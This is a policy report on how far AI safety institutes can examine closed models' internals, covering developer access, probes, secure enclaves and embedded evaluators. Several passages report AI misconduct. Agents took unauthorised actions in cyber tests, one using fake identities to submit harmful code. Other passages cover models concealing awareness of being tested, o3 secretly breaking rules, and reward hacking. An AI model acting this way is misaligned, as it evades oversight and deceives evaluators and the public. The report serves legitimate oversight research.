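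The institutes also cooperate through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In February 2026 it published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluating AI, according to NIST. It is not established what position the list takes on model internals, or whether the network's joint tests have used white-box methods. Institutes would find it harder to agree on such methods than on benchmarks. They can run the same benchmark questions through the same API and compare scores, but a joint probing exercise would need a shared open-weight model, the same layer and training data, and a common way to set the threshold. UK AISI's results changed substantially with these choices.

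In the following comparison, "not established" means that the answer could be yes.

| Body | White-box research in house | White-box research funded | Access to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes, on open-weight models | Yes, through the Alignment Project | Voluntary; includes full reasoning and some token probabilities from Anthropic |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Not established, even for open-weight models | Not established | Voluntary agreements; models with reduced safeguards |
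| EU AI Office | Not established | Not established | Legal power since August 2026, which can cover weights; use not established |
| Canada | Not established | Indirectly, through the Alignment Project | Not established |
| Australia | Not established | Indirectly, through the Alignment Project | Not established |
| Japan | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Singapore | Not established | Not established | Not established |
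| South Korea | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| France | Not established | Not established | Not established; EU powers over general-purpose models belong to the Commission |
| International network | Not established for its joint tests | Not established | No legal power of its own established |

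## How missing access to weights limits what institutes invest: 2024 to 2026

UK AISI's published studies of activations have all used open-weight models. Its tests of closed models have relied on what the developers agreed to show.

### What developers have shared

OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it names the US and UK institutes among its testing partners. OpenAI also says that outside assessors received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, but a tester with access to one may only be able to send it prompts.

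In September 2025, Anthropic described a closer arrangement, in which government researchers had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also had early safeguards and data from the classifiers that filter harmful requests, which they used while trying to get past these protections. This access helps testers attack a model's defences but doesn't require the developer to share activations.

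Testers have often had little time to evaluate models. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They acknowledge that some testers have recently had more time and have seen models' written reasoning, but say that access remains inconsistent and that testers often cannot verify what companies tell them.

UK AISI has since received full reasoning from Anthropic's models and some token probabilities from Mythos 5. It also had fine-tuning access to some closed models by May 2025. Private testers have had comparable access. In early 2026, several developers took part in a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information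 about how the developer used and monitored AI.

It is not known whether any institute has received activations from a closed model. In the closest known case, Goodfire, a private company, agreed in November 2026 to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

### Shut out of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, to approved partners only. It had declined to submit the model to UK AISI for testing, although it had given access to similar American organisations. The Financial Times first reported this, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* summarises its report. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, though UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

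By 25 September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models, according to reports cited in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October it emerged that Washington had asked the companies to withhold their models from UK AISI, and that the White House had dropped this request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. It is unclear whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1.

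The American request may not have been the only reason for the exclusion. Weeks before the release, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one test, an agent used invented identities to try to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards. Ticong also points out that Anthropic had let UK AISI test Mythos 5 even though it restricted the model to selected American organisations, so the restriction on customers does not explain the exclusion.

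The institute could still test Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but this was a poor substitute. Safeguards on a public version can hide what the model can do, and limits on requests may leave a tester with too few runs to draw conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues explain. The institute would also find any problems only after release.

That October, representatives of both companies told the Commons business committee that they would act on warnings from UK AISI or the intelligence agencies. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if either presented convincing evidence of danger, and OpenAI's said it could halt the training or release of models it controlled, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. These promises give the institute's findings some force, but the institute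 can hardly gather convincing evidence of danger from a model it has never tested.

This dispute was about testing in general, and a request for activations would depend on the same goodwill. If an institute spent months building white-box tools for one company's systems, a decision in Washington could leave it unable to use them.

### Why a probe needs the model

Institutes test models to help a developer or a minister make decisions, such as whether the safeguards are strong enough for release. A method can't inform that decision if it can't run on the model. A manager choosing whether to spend a month on new hacking tests or on probes knows that the hacking tests will run on the next closed model, while the probes will run only if the developer cooperates and may not work even then.

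Suppose, for illustration, that a manager at an institute sees a one in five chance of getting activations from the next model, and a one in three chance that a probe would work on it. The chance of a usable result is then one in fifteen. Guaranteed access would raise it to one in three, while a perfect probe with no better access would raise it only to one in five. An institute facing such odds could consider interpretability promising and still spend little on it.

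Short deadlines make the problem worse. An institute can write black-box tests in advance and run them on any model, but it has to retrain a probe for each new model, because a pattern learned from one model's activations generally doesn't carry over to another's. It then has to check whether the new probe's results are reliable. In the auditing game, the blue team spent 160 person-hours, a full week for four people, on five models before it was allowed to fine-tune them, and it still did not trust its probes. Training a sparse autoencoder would take even longer.

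UK AISI has tended to choose methods based on the access it has. It used token probabilities once Anthropic shared them, and it studies reasoning that most outsiders cannot see. It would probably use activations too if it had access to them. However, it did not include activations in the list of access needs it published in 2024, before any of its own results could have discouraged it from asking for them.

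### Practising on open models

Researchers without access to the weights of closed models can still develop methods on open ones. How much this limits their work depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In April 2026 the American centre estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. More capable open and closed models have appeared since, so the lag may now be shorter or longer.

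For many questions, open models' eight-month lag behind closed ones hardly matters. A researcher studying what happens when a developer trains a model against a probe can learn a great deal from an open model, particularly now that the largest have more than a trillion parameters. UK AISI's later work also suggests that simple probes generally do better on more capable models, so success on an open model gives some reason for optimism about closed ones.

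Test awareness is harder to study on open models, because it changed a lot in closed models within about seven months. UK AISI published its first alignment results on Claude models in November 2025. In the full version of that study, the best of four models could tell simulated transcripts from real ones 62% of the time. In June 2026 the figure for Mythos 5 was 84%. The two tests were not identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, an open model used to study test awareness may have much less of it than the closed model awaiting release.

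Differences in training, as well as capability, can limit what researchers learn about closed models from open-weight ones. When UK AISI recreated Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment on four open-weight models, the models learned to cheat but became misaligned only inconsistently. The result might differ from Anthropic's because the models differ, because the training differed, or because the effect is fragile in any model. Without Claude's weights and the details of its training, the team could not test these explanations one at a time, so it could not tell how far its result applied to Claude.

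An institute can reuse a method developed on open models, but it still has to test that method on the closed model, which requires access that only the developer can give.

### What readers of the text miss

Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in spring 2026, gives some idea of what outsiders might be missing. Its researchers looked for evaluation awareness in what the model wrote and in its activations. They used probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and an "activation verbalizer", a tool that describes activations in words. They found unexpressed awareness in 6.5% of cases and expressed awareness in 0.8%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports these figures and argues for giving outside testers the same tools.

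In 1,000 transcripts, that would be about 65 cases of silent awareness and eight visible in the text. Someone with only the text would find about one case in nine, assuming the two groups don't overlap and the internal readings are correct.

The second assumption is doubtful, because detectors raise false alarms. If a detector flags a share $a$ of transcripts, catches a share $d$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the true share of aware transcripts is

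$$p = \frac{a - f}{d - f}$$

Suppose the detector catches 80% of real cases. If its false alarm rate is 1%, a reading of 6.5% means the model was silently aware in about 7% of transcripts. If the false alarm rate is 5%, the true share is 2%, and at 6% it falls to about 0.7%. Apollo Research gives no error rates for Anthropic's tools, and an outsider would need access to the activations to estimate them.

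Anthropic has other evidence that the readings are meaningful. When its researchers suppressed the patterns related to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This suggests the patterns affect how the models behave in tests, though crude changes to a model's activations can also cause odd behaviour on their own. Separately, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, another tool for putting activations into words, and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness 16% of the time. Because the methods differ, this figure doesn't confirm the 6.5%.

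Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed the reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning into other cases, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness of being tested would thus have made o3 look better behaved in an ordinary test than it was.

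This experiment required editing the model's written reasoning and letting it continue, without access to activations. That is more access than an ordinary user has but much less than reading the model's internals requires. An institute that cannot get activations could reasonably ask for this editing access first, though it would not help with a model that recognises a test and writes nothing about it.

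### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Two proposals from 2026 are attempts to specify what access testers should get instead.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels, each of which combines access to the model with information about it. The information can include training data, details of safeguards, and the company's own test results. They match the levels to three standards of practice mentioned in the EU's code for general-purpose models:

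| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

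Deeper access should make a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability and, with more context and time to repeat tests, less likely to report one that isn't there. Charnock and colleagues add that testers need continued access to the same version of a model, since nobody can replicate a result on a model that the company has replaced. UK AISI's access to Mythos 5 falls between AL1 and AL2 on this scale, because the institute saw some probabilities but is not known to have seen activations.

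Apollo Research wrote the other proposal with AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. They want evaluators to receive at least the model's raw written reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and intermediate activations. If a company can steer its model to be less aware that it is being tested, they say outsiders should get a "steerable endpoint", an interface that lets them do the same. They also want parity, meaning that outsiders get the access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that this access is unnecessary or that something else works equally well.

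The proposal is titled as a call for white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues class limited access to activations as grey-box, so the two proposals are closer than they look. They differ mainly on how soon access to activations should become normal. Apollo Research and AVERI want it by default wherever someone can reasonably suspect test awareness or sandbagging. They also say evaluators should assume that test awareness is always present, which together would require access to activations in nearly every evaluation of this kind.

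Parity is the most persuasive of their demands. A company can refuse a request for activations by saying that probes are unproven, but that is harder to argue once it has used probes in its own safety assessment. The rule would also adjust as methods improve, so a regulator would not need to list them. However, a company could avoid sharing a tool by not using it in official assessments, or by showing that the access is unnecessary.

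The proposal is less convincing when it claims that signals in activations are harder to suppress through training than signals in outputs. This may be true, but probes did much worse in UK AISI's work on models trained to deceive, and the institute still lists training against a lie detector as an open problem.

Apollo Research would benefit from deeper access to AI models, since it specialises in detecting deception by them and could offer more with that access. It says in a footnote that it works with all the frontier companies on pre-release tests. However, its best evidence comes partly from Anthropic, which does not obviously benefit from suggesting that outsiders are missing something.

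### Security, secrets and staff

Charnock and colleagues favour wider access, but they list several practical reasons for companies to refuse it. A tester who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers will learn how to defeat them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a malicious tester carry out a cyberattack. People who evaluate several companies' models may also unintentionally pass technical ideas between them.

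UK AISI's trouble with Mythos 5 shows that a model could also do damage itself during a test. That is a reason to keep powerful models off the open internet during testing, but it isn't a strong reason to withhold activations, which a tester can record while the model answers harmless questions on an isolated machine.

Most of the suggested remedies are ordinary security measures from other industries. Companies can give testers temporary accounts, limit each tester's access to what the job requires, log what they do, and keep sensitive documents in a supervised room. For the model itself, "structured access" lets a tester run approved analyses through an interface without receiving the weights.

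A secure enclave could go further. This is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the institute loads its probe, and the hardware issues a signed record of the program it is running, which both sides can check before they release the keys. Only the agreed scores come out, so neither side sees what the other loaded. To confirm that the enclave contains the model the public will use, the institute would also need a fingerprint of the weights to compare with the deployed version.

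Zero-knowledge proofs serve a similar purpose but use mathematics instead of special hardware. They let a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. Neither tool is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

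Staffing problems are harder to fix with technology. The extra work falls to the developer's staff, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a dedicated liaison, which would help most if companies dealt with many evaluators in the same way. Evaluators are also short of staff. When three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

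Security and staffing are good reasons for companies to start with a small pilot on one model, but they don't justify refusing access permanently, since the same companies have begun to let outsiders work inside their offices.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, watch models develop during training and speak directly to staff. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it.

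Anthropic started with METR, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access under two lower tiers.

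Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Not knowing the architecture could seriously hinder interpretability research, since a researcher normally has to know how a model's layers fit together to decide what to record and what to change. Anthropic could solve this by providing tools that hide the architecture and return only the results. It is unclear whether METR has asked for such tools, and its work so far concerns wider questions of risk.

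An earlier METR project shows how little of the evidence may reach the public. Anthropic let METR review internal data to judge how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. This work was separate from the embedded evaluations, as an Anthropic co-founder stresses in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

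The Commons business committee then asked about the missing evidence. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report or the omitted information because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. METR had seen more than Parliament could, so a private evaluator's access doesn't guarantee that a government can check the evaluator's findings.

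OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Depending on the project, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the research lab Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests.

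The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will use its own interpretability software to analyse model internals and monitor training. This is the clearest case of an outside organisation working on a closed model's internals. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but an institute would need more independence from OpenAI than Goodfire has.

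Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, notes that the company can withhold information from Apollo Research because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and can choose which staff Apollo meets. Zvi agrees that the access falls well short of an employee's, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work itself. Their criticism seems fair, but the agreements still weaken the claim that outsiders cannot safely study a closed model from within.

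Neither Goodfire nor Anthropic has named a government institute as an evaluator. UK AISI could ask to join, or could send its own probes for either company's staff to run. It already has relationships with both companies, and asking staff to run one probe on one model with a fixed set of prompts would be a much smaller request than asking for office passes for six people.

### Three explanations

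Lack of access to weights explains why UK AISI studies activations in open models and text from closed ones, and why it used token probabilities once it could see them. But it doesn't explain why white-box work remains a minor part of what the institute publishes about open models, or why the American centre's published tests of open-weight Chinese models show no sign of white-box methods.

Immature methods limit institutes' investment in interpretability more than missing access to weights does. In one game, UK AISI's blue team had the weights but still could not trust its probes, and fine-tuning was the most useful technique. The institute's oversight report also describes white-box methods as too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. But Anthropic found readings of the model's internals useful enough to include in its assessment of Mythos Preview. Its researchers know their own models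 and can repeat an experiment for months, so a method may be good enough for them but too unreliable for an institute with only a week. More access and time would make the same method more mature in practice.

The two problems also reinforce each other. An institute can't show that a probe works on frontier models without testing it on one, and a developer has little reason to share activations for a probe that nobody has shown to work. UK AISI could keep spending more on open models without resolving this.

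The third explanation is that institutes have deliberately left interpretability to developers and academics. The Alignment Project's grants support this, as does UK AISI's founding paper, under which the institute was meant to do what others cannot or do not. But the institute kept doing its own research on lie detection while it funded other people's, and the project's second funding round did not open in 2026. Even if developers are the best people to invent the tools, someone else has to be able to run them, because a government cannot rely on a company's reading of its own model when the test is meant to check that company.

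These explanations can all be partly true, and the published record can't settle how much each contributes. Several events would help:

| Event | If access is the main limit | If methods are the main limit | If institutes prefer to leave it to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer offers UK AISI activations from a model before release | The institute uses them, and does so again for later models | It tries them and goes back to text and fine-tuning | It asks for the developer's own findings instead |
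| The American centre gets more staff and tests another open-weight Chinese model | Little change, because it already has the weights | It adds fine-tuning but not probes | It cites or commissions outside interpretability work |
| The EU AI Office uses its legal power to request access to a model | It asks to inspect activations | It asks for fine-tuning or a version with weaker safeguards | It asks for the company's interpretability results |

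The offer to UK AISI would be the most informative of these, especially if it gave the institute several weeks to work. A few days with the activations might produce another inconclusive result, which would look like evidence against the methods when the cause was a lack of time.

UK AISI may already have some evidence, since it knows which developers it has asked for activations, what they answered, and how many staff it would have assigned to the work. It could publish the number of requests and refusals without naming the companies. If it has never asked, refusals can't have limited its investment, though expecting a refusal may have kept it from asking.
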